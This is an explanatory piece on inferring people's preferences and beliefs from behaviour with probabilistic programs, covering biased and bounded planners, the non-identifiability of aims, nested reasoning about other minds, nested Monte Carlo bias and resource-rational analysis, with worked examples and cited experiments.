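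If Beth's detour to the café takes her past a closed noodle shop, another possible explanation is that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. Her route is most probable when she valued noodles highly if she believed the shop was open, but it is no evidence about noodles if she knew it was closed. An observer therefore can't infer what she wanted without also estimating what she believed.

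Allowing for biases can reverse the conclusion about which option a person prefers. In another example, a person eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, taking the same long detour as Beth to reach the café. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café lunch as noise. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café and gave in to temptation on the other two days. That probability rises if the designer assigns a lower prior probability to very noisy choices.

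### Comparing the model with human observers

To check whether these inferences are sensible, Evans and colleagues showed the same walks to people and asked what explained them.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw two lunches that suggested a preference for the café, then either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that the character had accurate information about the restaurants. They then scored, from 1 to 3, four explanations that the researchers had chosen from the most common answers in a pilot study. Giving in to temptation scored highest for Alice and avoiding temptation scored highest for Beth, ahead of explanations such as a wish for variety. The set-up favoured these answers, because the earlier lunches made a simple taste for doughnuts less likely and the accurate information ruled out a false belief.

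The second experiment removed both kinds of help. This time 31 people explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and other. One participant suggested that the character had not known about the closer doughnut shop. The model's three leading explanations matched the participants', with temptation below false belief and preference in both cases. Temptation ranks lower in the model because it explains the walks only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, so the probability it gives the walks is fairly low when averaged over all the utilities the prior allows. The agreement is encouraging, but matching the top three is not a demanding test when there are only four categories and one of them is "other".

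In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches and judged which restaurant the character preferred. 54% named the café, which she had chosen less often. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 0.59 and give a 95% margin of 7 percentage points, although the usual formula for 50 single answers gives about 14. The result is compatible with an even split on either margin. The two figures also measure different things. If every participant had been 59% confident in the café and named the likelier restaurant, all 50 would have named the café. The experiment does show fairly clearly that many people don't infer preferences by counting choices, since counting would have favoured the doughnut shop.

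All three experiments compare the model with observers. The researchers drew the walks to lunch to illustrate the theory, and no real person took them. The results are therefore evidence that the model explains behaviour roughly as an onlooker would, but not that it can predict what a real person will do. If onlookers are too ready to see temptation in a detour, a model that matches them will make the same mistake. Evans and colleagues assume that people judge preferences well in simple, familiar settings, and they list finding a different standard of comparison as a priority for later work. A direct test would fit the model to some of a person's real lunch choices and use it to predict the others.

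### People who plan as they go

In the softmax planner, errors enter when the person acts. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, place the errors in the planning instead. Their program, slightly simplified, is:

```
next_action(state, plan, goal):
    if plan does not cover state:
        budget = random_draw(search_budgets)
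        plan   = plan + search(state, goal, budget)
    return plan[state]
```

The person follows her plan until it runs out or something unexpected happens. She then looks ahead through a limited number of possible states, favouring those that seem close to her goal. She extends her plan with the steps that lead to a promising state, carries them out and then searches again. The limit is random because people give up thinking at different points, and the search is also noisy.

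Such a person can get stuck while doing what she intended. One of the test problems is a maze with single-use keys and gems behind locked doors. A player who wants the blue gem may use her first key on the nearest door and discover too late that she needed to collect two other keys. Her failure is still good evidence that she wanted the blue gem, and the program uses it that way.

To infer the goal, the program keeps a set of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. It discards guesses that conflict with what the player does and extends a plan only when she moves beyond its end. This saves much computation, because a standard softmax method has to work out good behaviour for every possible goal in advance. In the maze, the new method took an average of 0.86 seconds per step, while the standard method took 154 seconds and still hadn't converged.

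Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also compared their program's inferences with human judgements. Eight people judged the player's goal at intervals along ten paths, six of which were inefficient or unsuccessful. The program's inferences correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgement, against 0.51 for a softmax model given the full paths in advance. The two models differed most clearly when a player turned back to fetch a key she had missed. People and the program both used this as evidence of her goal. The softmax model still gave the wrong gem a high probability, because under softmax a player may undo her last few steps by mistake.

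They then tested the program on five people who were pursuing goals themselves, using 30 paths from each. After three quarters of a path, the program's first guess was correct 79% of the time in the maze, which had three possible goals, and 73% of the time in a task of spelling one of five words with blocks. Random guessing would be correct 33% and 20% of the time. This is better evidence about real people than agreement with onlookers, but the sample was tiny and the researchers reported no softmax result on the same paths. The program also had to pick a goal from a short list, which is easier than predicting the next move.

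The later paper *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) replaces the short list of goals with goals proposed from the player's actions so far. For example, a block marked "i" on top of one marked "n" suggests the word "pink". The model combines limited search with softmax noise in the actions. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) returns to softmax with full planning and acknowledges that this approach covers only unsystematic errors.

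### Opposite aims, identical actions

Each of these methods selects from explanations that a designer has allowed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without assuming anything about how rational the person is. They represent a person as a pair (*p*, *R*). The reward function *R* gives the value of each action in each state. The planner *p* includes all the person's biases and turns any reward function into a policy π specifying what the person does in every situation. A pair is compatible with the person's behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π. To make the problem as easy as possible, they suppose the observer knows π perfectly.

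Even then, her behaviour rules out no reward function at all. For any *R*, there is a planner that ignores *R* and produces π. A more troubling alternative keeps her reasoning intact and reverses both her aims and her use of it. In the softmax formula this takes two minus signs:

exp(α × EU) = exp((−α) × (−EU)).

Suppose the train is worth 2 to a traveller, the car is worth 1 and α is 3, so she takes the train 95% of the time. A second traveller values the train at −2 and the car at −1, and her α is −3. She prefers the car but usually chooses the option she likes less, so she also takes the train 95% of the time. The two are equally likely to make any given series of journeys, so we can't tell them apart however many journeys we observe. Evans and colleagues avoid this problem because they restrict α to values of 0 or more, which rules out the second traveller from the start.

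If a person is known to be rational, an observer can work out her payoffs, apart from their scale and zero point, by watching her in enough environments. If her rationality is unknown, watching her in more environments doesn't help, because the reversed traveller would act like the original in all of them. The machine could also fall far short of the best outcome. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever the machine does, its shortfall under some reward function will be at least half of the greatest possible.

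### Why simplicity does not settle it

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Running a compatible pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. But some absurd pairs are almost that simple. In one, the person wants nothing and just follows π. In another, she wants only to do whatever π prescribes. Each adds only a line or two to π, so both are among the simplest explanations available. The pair with opposite aims differs from the true pair by two minus signs, so it is about as simple.

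They then argue that the true pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which of the person's actions are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include such details. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as a mistake, and the same person may change their mind after hearing an argument.

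Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claims about the absurd pairs and the opposite pair, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They also find that counting a program's running time as part of its complexity does not help. The claim that the true pair is more complex is only a conjecture, and it is open to doubt. If people do act by combining aims with some method of planning, the shortest program for their behaviour might already contain both, and the true pair would then add very little complexity.

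Even if the conjecture is false, the opposite pair remains possible. Its extra symbols may make it somewhat less probable initially, but no later observation will widen the gap. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up by one of the paper's authors, contrasts preferences with theories in physics. If two theories make exactly the same predictions, nobody needs to know which is right to make predictions. But a machine that has to act on a person's preferences needs to know what they are, because helping the traveller who likes the train would mean thwarting the one who hates it.

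How much this matters depends on the game. A software agent that haggles with a customer has its own payoffs and needs to know only the probability of each reply, which is the same under both explanations. The travel assistant's payoffs are supposed to equal the traveller's, so if it misjudges her aims, it also misjudges its own payoffs.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People infer each other's aims all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour. The rule that α can't be negative is a simple example. On this view, a designer can infer preferences from behaviour only after supplying some normative assumptions.

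Evidence about how the person reached her decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who has a very strong hand and stays in against Bob, who is betting with great confidence. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his manner that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Her reasoning would be different in each case, so an observer who could inspect it might tell which she wanted. The observer would still need to know which part of her thinking was about the cards and which was about Bob, and identifying those parts in a human brain also requires assumptions.

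A third approach is to learn the person's biases from her behaviour across many tasks. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who blames impatience might infer that the student enjoys working through the night, when the student had misjudged how long the work would take. Since a designer can't list every such bias, Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to model how a person plans.

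The researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough to identify the person's aims, because someone with the opposite aims who consistently planned against them would act the same way. The researchers therefore tried two further assumptions. In the first version, the network learned from 7,000 tasks in which the person's aims were known, then inferred the aims in 1,000 others. In the second, no aims were known, and the network was first trained to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted.

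The demonstrators were all simulated agents that moved around small grids containing good and bad squares. They included perfect planners, Naive and Sophisticated discounters, short-sighted planners, and planners who were over- or underconfident about where a step would take them. Each type came with and without softmax noise. Shah and colleagues scored each method by how much of the possible reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred aims.

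| How the method treated the demonstrator's planning | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Learned it from tasks with known aims | 89.5% |
| Learned it, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Assumed softmax choice | 79.7% |
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Learned it with no starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the biases did better on average than assuming the wrong ones, and learning them with no starting point failed almost completely, as expected from the argument about opposite aims. But the network was an imperfect planner, which reduced its accuracy. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation that ignored bias, the score for a perfect demonstrator was 98.1%, while the two learning methods scored about 87%. They concluded that the benefit of learning biases was smaller than the loss from using a neural network to plan.

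In these grids, however, ignoring noise could lower the score far more than ignoring a bias. The exact calculation scored about 96% for noise-free Naive and Sophisticated demonstrators, whose biases it ignored, but 8.7% for an otherwise perfect demonstrator with softmax noise. Its average over all demonstrators was only 71.9%. The pattern may not hold outside these grids, because in them a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, however odd the route. Real people may also use different shortcuts for different tasks, which would undermine the assumption that makes learning across tasks possible.

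### When the bias is already known

Even if the designer knows exactly how a person plans, the person's aims may still be uncertain. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) study people who change their minds because of how they discount the future. In their main example, buying a gym membership has a value of −1, exercising −16, and the benefits that follow 30. With hyperbolic discounting and *k* = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it beats going home, which is worth 0. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. A Naive person buys the membership and doesn't use it, while a Sophisticated person foresees this and never buys it. They also consider a Resolute person, who sticks to her original plan and exercises.

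A second Naive person has the same *k* and α as the first but quite different aims. She enjoys having a membership, slightly dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from it. Her payoffs are invented here to match the first person's behaviour.

| | Wants to be fit | Likes having a membership |
|---|---|---|
| Value of buying | −1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Value of the later benefits | 30 | 0 |
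| At the start: buying, compared with going home | 1 | 1 |
| At the gym: exercising, compared with going home | −1 | −1 |
| Undiscounted total: buying and exercising | 13 | 0 |
| Undiscounted total: buying and going home | −1 | 1 |

In Skalse and Abate's version of the Naive planner, which adds noise to actions but not to plans, the comparisons at the start and at the gym determine every choice probability. These probabilities are the same for both women, so an observer could never tell them apart from their choices. But a patient adviser would tell the first to exercise and the second to go home.

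Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. They consider tasks that end after a limited number of steps and give the person some influence over what happens. If she discounts the first step of delay by a different factor from the adviser's, then for any aims she might have, other aims would produce the same behaviour but call for different advice. The result covers Naive, Sophisticated and Resolute people, and holds even with unlimited data from the task.

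The proof concerns behaviour in a single environment, so this ambiguity is easier to resolve than the one between opposite aims. The assistant could offer each woman the chance to commit today to a session tomorrow. The offer is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 to the woman who wants to be fit, so she will probably accept, and −0.5 to the other, who will probably decline.

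## Programs in which people reason about one another

If a woman realises that the assistant is offering her a gym session to find out what she wants, she may accept or decline partly to influence what it books for her later, and not only to express her preferences. The programs described so far can't represent this, because the people in them reason about trains, phone warnings and doughnut shops but never about another reasoner. The travel game as described so far also leaves out this kind of reasoning, even though whether the traveller takes the train depends on what she expects the assistant to book, which depends on what she thinks the assistant expects of her.

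### Conditioning inside the model

In the traveller's first program, the `condition` line represented what the assistant had observed, and the simulated traveller only flipped coins. *Reasoning about reasoning by nested conditioning* (Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2014) lets the modeller also use conditioning inside the part of the program that represents a person. If reasoning is conditioning, one person's reasoning about another's is a conditioned program that runs a second conditioned program. The planner who predicted her own later choices was already an example, since each simulated future self weighted its actions with `factor`, and the same technique can simulate another person.

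Goodman, in *The Principles and Practice of Probabilistic Programming*, explains why this needs no special machinery. If random programs can call themselves, a programmer can define conditioning as an ordinary function. One way to write it is:

```
conditioned(program, test):
    result = program()
    if test(result): return result
    return conditioned(program, test)
```

This is the guess-and-check method described earlier, in a form that any other code can call.

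*Guessing game (Church) in Racket Gamble*, a model translated from Church, describes a game in which Ann and Ben each name a number from 0 to 9 and win if the numbers add up to 13. Ben hears Ann's number before he chooses, but he wrongly believes that any total above 8 wins. Ann knows about his mistake.

```
ben(a):
    b = uniform_draw(0 to 9)
    condition(a + b > 8)           # what Ben thinks wins
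    return b

ann():
    a = uniform_draw(0 to 9)
    condition(a + ben(a) == 13)    # what really wins
    return a
```

If Ann says 9, Ben thinks every number wins, so he has a one in ten chance of picking 4, the number they need. If she says 4, he chooses among 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, so he has a one in five chance of picking the 9 they need. The program therefore returns 4 twice as often as 9, with probabilities of 0.24 and 0.12.

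Putting both tests into one unnested program would give a different answer. That program would discard every run in which Ben's draw failed his own test, including half the runs in which Ann said 4, and it would return each number from 4 to 9 equally often. In the nested version, a failed test makes Ben draw again but doesn't change Ann's number. This represents her problem correctly, because the ideas Ben rejects in his head don't undo her move.

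The inner program doesn't have to represent a mind. The textbook chapter *Inference about inference* introduces nesting with a factory where a tester removes faulty widgets. The tester is a filter, which is also a conditioned program, and an observer who sees only the widgets that pass has to reason about it without knowing how strict it is.

### The meeting game

Stuhlmüller and Goodman also model a coordination problem of a kind associated with the economist Thomas Schelling. Ann and Ben want to meet for a drink but can't contact each other, and there are two bars. The first is slightly more popular, so without further thought each of them would go there with probability 0.55. Because the friends are alike, one function can represent both:

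```
meet(depth):
    bar = "first" if flip(0.55) else "second"
    if depth > 0: condition(bar == meet(depth - 1))
    return bar
```

At depth 0, Ann follows the general preference. At depth 1, she imagines a friend who does the same, and keeps only the runs in which the two of them end up in the same bar. At depth 2, the friend she imagines is also imagining her. Without the depth limit, the function would call itself forever.

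Let *p* be the probability that the imagined friend goes to the first bar. The runs that satisfy the condition have weight 0.55*p* for the first bar and 0.45(1 − *p*) for the second. Each level therefore multiplies the odds on the first bar by 0.55/0.45, or 11/9.

| Depth | Probability of the first bar | Probability that two friends of this depth meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
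| 5 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Deeper reasoning turns a weak preference into something close to a convention, but only if the friends share it. If Ben leans towards the second bar as strongly as Ann leans towards the first, her probability of going to the first bar switches between 0.55 and 0.50 however deeply she thinks, because her odds are multiplied alternately by 11/9 and 9/11.

The result also depends on how the modeller writes the choice. Conditioning on a match differs from maximising the chance of one, since a perfect maximiser at depth 1 would always go to the first bar. Suppose that a meeting has utility 1 and that, above depth 0, each friend uses softmax choice, starting from a uniform draw. With α at 3, the probability of choosing the first bar rises with depth but levels off at 0.93. With α at 1, it falls from 0.55 to 0.52 to 0.51 and approaches 0.5, because each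 friend expects the other to choose almost at random, sees little advantage in either bar, and so chooses almost at random too.

### What depth means

Depth is how many times a person puts herself in the other's place. A depth of 10 is hard to take literally, so the last row of the table is better read as showing where the reasoning leads than as ten successive thoughts. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2025), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, cite research suggesting that adults can reliably manage up to four orders of belief about beliefs. They add that people find it easier to follow a chain through several people, such as Alice's view of Bob's view of Carol, than one that keeps returning to the same two. At depth 4, the friends go to the first bar with probability 0.73 and meet 61% of the time.

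People may stop reasoning at some depth because they can't go further or because they see no point in it. In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2014) treat depth as the result of weighing the effort of further reasoning against its benefit. The effort depends on how sophisticated the player is and the benefit on the payoffs, so the same person may think further when more is at stake. They also distinguish a player's own depth from her beliefs about how far her opponent can think. In `meet`, a person's own depth determines the depth she attributes to her friend, so a person of depth 3 always imagines a friend of depth 2. A modeller can remove this dependence by drawing the friend's depth at random, much as the cognitive hierarchy models of behavioural economics do.

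### Opponents, islanders and speakers

In slides that share the article's title, Chen and Chang (2019) describe how it models turn-based games for two players, such as noughts and crosses. One generic program covers all these games. It resembles the earlier softmax planner, except that after each move it calls the opponent's function instead of the player's own. An analyst can replace a strong opponent with one who falls for a particular trick without changing the rules of the game.

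Card games add hidden information. *Nesting Probabilistic Programs* (Rainforth, 2018) gives the example of a poker player deciding whether to bluff. She simulates what her opponent would do with each hand he might hold, and the simulated opponent has to infer her hand from her bet. He may fold if he infers that her hand is strong, so she has to model his inference to work out what a bluff is worth.

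The blue-eyed islanders puzzle takes this kind of reasoning further. Nobody on the island knows the colour of their own eyes or may discuss the subject, and anybody who works out their colour must announce it at noon the next day. A truthful stranger tells the whole tribe that at least one of them has blue eyes. If there is exactly one, she sees no other blue eyes and announces the next day. If there are two, each sees the other, notices that nobody announces on the first day, and concludes that her own eyes must be blue. They both announce on the second day. With three, it happens on the third day, and so on. A program for one islander could look like this:

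```
islander(day, history, others_blue):
    mine  = flip(0.5)                  # are my own eyes blue?
    total = others_blue + mine
    condition(total > 0)               # what the stranger said
    condition(simulate(day - 1, total) == history)
    return mine
```

The function `simulate` replays the previous days with `total` blue-eyed people by running `islander` for each of them. The islander keeps only the eye colours that would have led to the announcements she has seen.

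Chen and Chang point out that allowing for accidental announcements takes one additional line of code. That line would go in `simulate` and make a simulated islander announce by mistake with probability 0.1. A modeller working on paper would have to rework the whole chain of deductions. Suppose an islander sees one blue-eyed neighbour, who announces on the first day. Without accidents, this proves that the islander's own eyes aren't blue, because otherwise the neighbour couldn't have known. With accidents, the neighbour announces for certain if the islander's eyes aren't blue and with probability 0.1 if they are. If the islander starts from even odds, her probability of having blue eyes falls to 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, rather than to zero.

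If two or more islanders have blue eyes, everybody can see that the stranger's statement is true before the stranger makes it. The public announcement matters because it makes the fact common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. The program represents this with a single line in `islander` that conditions on the stranger's statement, so every islander inside every simulation also conditions on it.

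The same technique models how people understand language. Goodman describes a listener who reasons about a speaker who is reasoning about a naive listener. Suppose the traveller thinks it equally likely that all the trains are running or only some, and then hears that "some" are. A naive listener, who takes the word literally, learns nothing, since "some" is true in both cases. A speaker who knows that all are running could say "some", which leaves the naive listener with a 50% chance of guessing correctly, or "all", which makes a correct guess certain. If he chooses in proportion to those chances, he says "some" one time in three. If only some trains are running, he can truthfully say only "some". The traveller, who reasons about this speaker, concludes that the probability that some trains aren't running is 1/(1 + 1/3), or 0.75.

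### The cost of nesting

Guess-and-check becomes slow when programs are nested. In the meeting game, about half of all attempts fail at each level, and each attempt needs a new sample from the level below. On average, one sample at depth 10 takes about 650 draws by the innermost friend, and one at depth 20 takes about 280,000.

Nearly all of this work is repetition, because every call to `meet(9)` has the same distribution. Stuhlmüller and Goodman's remedy is dynamic programming, which reuses stored answers as memoization did for the planner. Their algorithm translates the program into a network of sums and products, and then into a system of equations whose solution is the distribution. For `meet(1)`, let *x* be the probability that the function returns the first bar. Both friends draw the first bar with probability 0.3025. They draw different bars with probability 0.495, in which case the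 search starts again. So

*x* = 0.3025 + 0.495*x*,

which gives *x* = 0.3025/0.505, or 0.60. A loop that could in principle run for ever has become one line of algebra. The equation for depth 2 uses this answer, and so on, so twenty levels need only twenty such equations. According to Chen and Chang, the algorithm's cost grows linearly with depth, while that of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard sampling method, grows exponentially.

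How much computation this saves depends on how often the same subproblem comes up. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games but only 5,478 positions, so the program can reuse most of its work. Go has far too many positions for this, and Chen and Chang note that the approach doesn't scale to it. The algorithm in Stuhlmüller's thesis also requires discrete choices. A pedestrian and a driver approaching the same crossing can be at any point along their paths, and each keeps revising a guess about the other's intentions. The nested reasoning has to be repeated as they move, and two subproblems are hardly ever identical.

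When the options can be listed, newer tools can do the exact calculation automatically. Chandra and colleagues designed the language memo in 2025 specifically for models of people reasoning about one another. It calculates with whole tables of possibilities instead of sampling. The tutorial *Recursive Beliefs* uses memo for a game in which New York Times readers each chose a whole number from 0 to 100. The modeller lists the 101 options and then writes a level-k model, in which players differ in how many steps they reason. Table size limits this method, since three players with 101 options each already have over a million combinations of choices. Another approach is to run an automatic checker on the program. *Reasoning about Reasoning*, a research lab's blog post, uses one called POPACheck to calculate the probability that Alice and Bob agree on the more popular café.

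### Why more samples may not help

Analysts go back to sampling when a model is too large to solve exactly. Rainforth showed that, for nested programs, taking more samples can fail to bring the estimate closer to the truth, contrary to what analysts usually expect. He calls the operation that can fail "nested inference". He uses "nested conditioning" for a different operation, which weights an outer program by an estimate of how probable the inner program's observations are, and which does converge to the right answer.

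The difficulty arises because, to get the distribution of Ben's answers, the program has to divide by the probability that his draw passes his test. In the guessing game, this probability is 0.5 if Ann says 4 and 1 if she says 9. In a larger model, the program can only estimate it by simulation. Suppose the true value is 0.5 and a short simulation gives 0.25 half the time and 0.75 the other half. These estimates average 0.5, but their reciprocals, 4 and 1.33, average 2.67 instead of the correct 2. Repeating the outer program a million times, with equally short inner simulations, produces a very precise estimate of the wrong value, 2.67.

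For one level of nesting, Rainforth derives the average squared error of a standard sampling method as approximately

σ²/*N*<sub>0</sub> + δ²/*N*<sub>1</sub>²,

where *N*<sub>0</sub> is the number of outer samples, *N*<sub>1</sub> is the number of inner samples for each outer one, and σ and δ are constants that depend on the model. If *N*<sub>1</sub> stays fixed, the second term never shrinks. Both numbers have to grow, and the cost rises steeply with depth. Ordinary sampling needs ten times as much computation to cut the squared error by a factor of ten. With the best division of effort, the guaranteed rate for one nested level requires about 32 times as much, and for four levels 1,000 times.

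This problem affected software that people were using. Rainforth ran a small nested model in Anglican, a relative of Church, and compared the output with a reference calculation that used five million outer samples and a thousand inner samples for each. Anglican's output was clearly wrong and resembled the result of ignoring the inner observation. Anglican was in effect using two inner samples every time. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) also reports that the systems of the time didn't increase the inner computation, which is necessary for correct answers. Rainforth's remedy is to give later inner simulations more samples than earlier ones, for instance in proportion to the square root of the number of outer samples so far. Earlier results can then stay as they are, and in his test the output matched the reference.

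Guess-and-check avoids the bias because each result it accepts is an exact sample, however long it takes to find. The bias comes from the quick approximations people use instead.

Softmax models have a related weakness, because the exponential of an estimate is also biased. Suppose one action is worth 1 for certain and another is worth 3 or −1 with equal probability, so both have an expected utility of 1. With α at 1, a softmax chooser should pick each half the time. If the program estimates expected utility from a single simulated outcome, the risky action gets an average weight of (e³ + e⁻¹)/2, or 10.2, compared with 2.7 for the safe one. The simulated person then picks the risky action 79% of the time, which an analyst could easily mistake for a taste for risk.

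Some researchers would keep the approximation on purpose. In their slides *Theory of mind and bounded rationality without interpretive overhead*, Shan and Kiselyov pair bounded rationality with approximate inference. If people imagine only one or two things an opponent might do, a program with two inner samples could predict them better than an exact one. But the number of samples is then a claim about the person, which the modeller has to test.

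### Whether people reason this way

Bolander and colleagues tested recursive reasoning with a game about two co-workers who come to work by bus. They arrive ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10, and each knows only her own arrival time. Without communicating, each goes either to the canteen for coffee or to her office. Anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go to her office. Players started with $10 and lost money in every round. A player who said she was very certain that both would choose the same place lost 1 cent if both chose the canteen, 2 cents if both chose the office, and $9.21 if they chose differently.

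Somebody who arrives at 8:30 knows that her colleague came by 8:40 at the latest, so they both have time for coffee. But if he came at 8:40, he can't rule out that she came at 8:50, and at 8:50 she couldn't have ruled out that he would come at 9:00 and go to his office. However early she arrives, it is never common knowledge that both of them came before 9:00. Any plan in which people go to the canteen at some arrival times and to their offices at 9:00 must therefore switch at some point, and colleagues who arrive on opposite sides of that point will miss each other. The only plan without this risk is for both to go to their offices every day, which would leave each player with $9.80 after ten rounds.

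The 680 people who played online kept $2.36 on average, and only 46 of the 340 pairs finished ten rounds with any money left. Players chose the canteen about 90% of the time at 8:40 and about half the time at 8:50, and these proportions barely changed over the rounds. Two groups of students on artificial intelligence courses, playing for imaginary money, kept about a quarter of their starting sum.

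These choices alone don't show that anybody reasoned badly. If a colleague goes to the canteen whenever there is time, somebody who arrives at 8:50 will miss him half the time whichever room she picks. At 8:40 the canteen was the better choice, given how the others behaved. A shallow nested program reproduces the pattern. Suppose a colleague of depth 0 goes to the canteen whenever she arrives before nine, a match is worth 1, and deeper colleagues use softmax choice with α = 4.4, a value chosen here to fit the pattern. At depth 2, the program predicts the canteen 49% of the time at 8:50 and 90% at 8:40.

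The players' stated beliefs are harder to reconcile with such a program. When asked what time they would have agreed on in advance as safe for the canteen, about 75% named a time from 8:30 to 8:50, and fewer than 4% correctly answered that no such time exists. This question is informative because an agreement would remove any doubt about the other player's reasoning. 89% also said that if they arrived at 8:10, it would be common knowledge that both players had come before 9:00. Bolander and colleagues acknowledge that some players may have understood "common knowledge" in its looser everyday sense.

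They also ran an abstract version with numbered cards and coloured stones in a class of 12 students, reading the rules aloud so that everyone knew that everyone had heard them. The choices followed a similar curve. In interviews afterwards, most students believed that low enough cards made the riskier stone safe, and only one had doubted this from the start. The class was small, but the result makes it less likely that a preference for coffee or a misunderstanding of the rules explains the results of the main experiment.

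Earlier experiments had found that people act differently under common knowledge when a public announcement makes it obvious. The canteen players had to work out what was common knowledge, and most seem to have stopped after a step or two of reasoning and treated the rest as settled. The depth-2 program stops equally early, but at 8:40 it still assigns a probability of about one quarter to missing the colleague. It can therefore predict a player's choice but misrepresent how safe she thinks it is.

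This difference could matter when a person and an assistant exchange messages. Bolander and colleagues describe Rubinstein's theoretical analysis of two players who confirm a change of plan over an unreliable connection. Whoever sent the last message can't know whether it arrived, so perfectly rational players keep to the old plan no matter how many confirmations arrive. An assistant that modelled the traveller as perfectly rational would expect her to ignore a confirmed switch from train to car. But if she resembles the canteen players, she will set off by car after one or two confirmations, without considering that the assistant may still be unsure of her plans.

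## Models of people with limited time and attention

The program that reproduced the canteen players' choices used a reasoning depth of 2 and an α of 4.4, and the modeller picked that α to fit the pattern. Nothing in the program explains why people stop after two steps instead of five, so it is little help in predicting how far they would go in another game. Griffiths and his colleagues try to derive such limits by asking how a person ought to think when thinking takes time and effort.

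### From the best answer to the best procedure

Models of people with limited time and attention start from Anderson's rational analysis, which assumes as little as possible about the limits on a person's computation. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, credit this method with explaining several apparent errors, such as the gambler's fallacy, by showing how everyday environments differ from the laboratory. But because the method leaves out most computational limits, it can't explain errors caused by a shortage of time or memory.

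Artificial intelligence researchers had already worked on a similar problem, which was how to design a program for slow hardware that has to act in real time. They call a program bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. Lieder and Griffiths apply the same standard to people. Out of the set *H* of mental procedures that a person's brain can carry out, the resource-rational one is

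*h*\* = argmax<sub>*h* in *H*</sub> { E[*u*(result of *h*)] − E[cost of *h*] }.

The first term is the expected utility of the decision the procedure produces. The cost depends on how long the procedure takes, how much mental capacity it uses, and what else the person could have done with that capacity.

The traveller who gets warnings on her phone illustrates this. As before, a running train is worth 2 to her, a closed line 0 and the car 1, and the phone is right 80% of the time. Suppose that reading the phone lowers her utility by 0.05, and that reading it and weighing the message against the line's past record lowers it by 0.15 in total. The table gives the expected utility of three procedures after subtracting these invented amounts.

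| Procedure | Line runs on 90% of days | Line runs on 70% of days |
|---|---|---|
| Always go to the station | 1.80 | 1.40 |
| Drive if there is a warning | 1.65 | 1.45 |
| Weigh the warning against the record | 1.65 | 1.35 |

On the reliable line, she does best to ignore the phone. A full calculation would send her to the station even after a warning, so it would lower her payoff by 0.15 without changing her decision. On the unreliable line, she does best to follow the phone without considering base rates, because a full calculation would again lead to the same actions but take more effort. Neglecting base rates is therefore sensible on the unreliable line but a mistake on the reliable one.

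The traveller doesn't compare the procedures herself, since that would take more effort than using the most demanding one. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly determined which procedure she uses. They also relax the standard, so that a procedure need only be the best one given what the person has learned about her environment. If she moved from the unreliable line to the reliable one, she might keep obeying the phone for some time.

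A full resource-rational analysis begins with a description of the problem the person faces and its ideal solution. The researcher then proposes which procedures the mind could use and how much time and mental effort each takes, finds the best one, and tests its predictions against data. If the predictions are wrong, the researcher revises the description of the problem or the estimates of time and effort and starts again. The analysis can also end while the predictions still don't match the data, provided the researcher has made a reasonable attempt to describe the person's limits accurately.

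### Deciding from a few imagined cases

People might make decisions by imagining a few ways things could turn out and picking the option that does best in most of them. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) ask in *One and Done* how many cases are worth imagining. They assume that the person draws each case, or sample, with the probability that a perfect reasoner would give it.

Suppose there are two options and the better one turns out right with probability *p* = 0.7. Someone with unlimited time always chooses it and is right 70% of the time. Someone who imagines a single case chooses it 70% of the time and the other option 30% of the time, so she is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. In general, if *q* is the probability that most of her samples favour the better option, her accuracy is

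*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*).

With three samples, *q* is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, and her accuracy is 61%. Adding only a second sample doesn't help, because it either agrees with the first or produces a tie.

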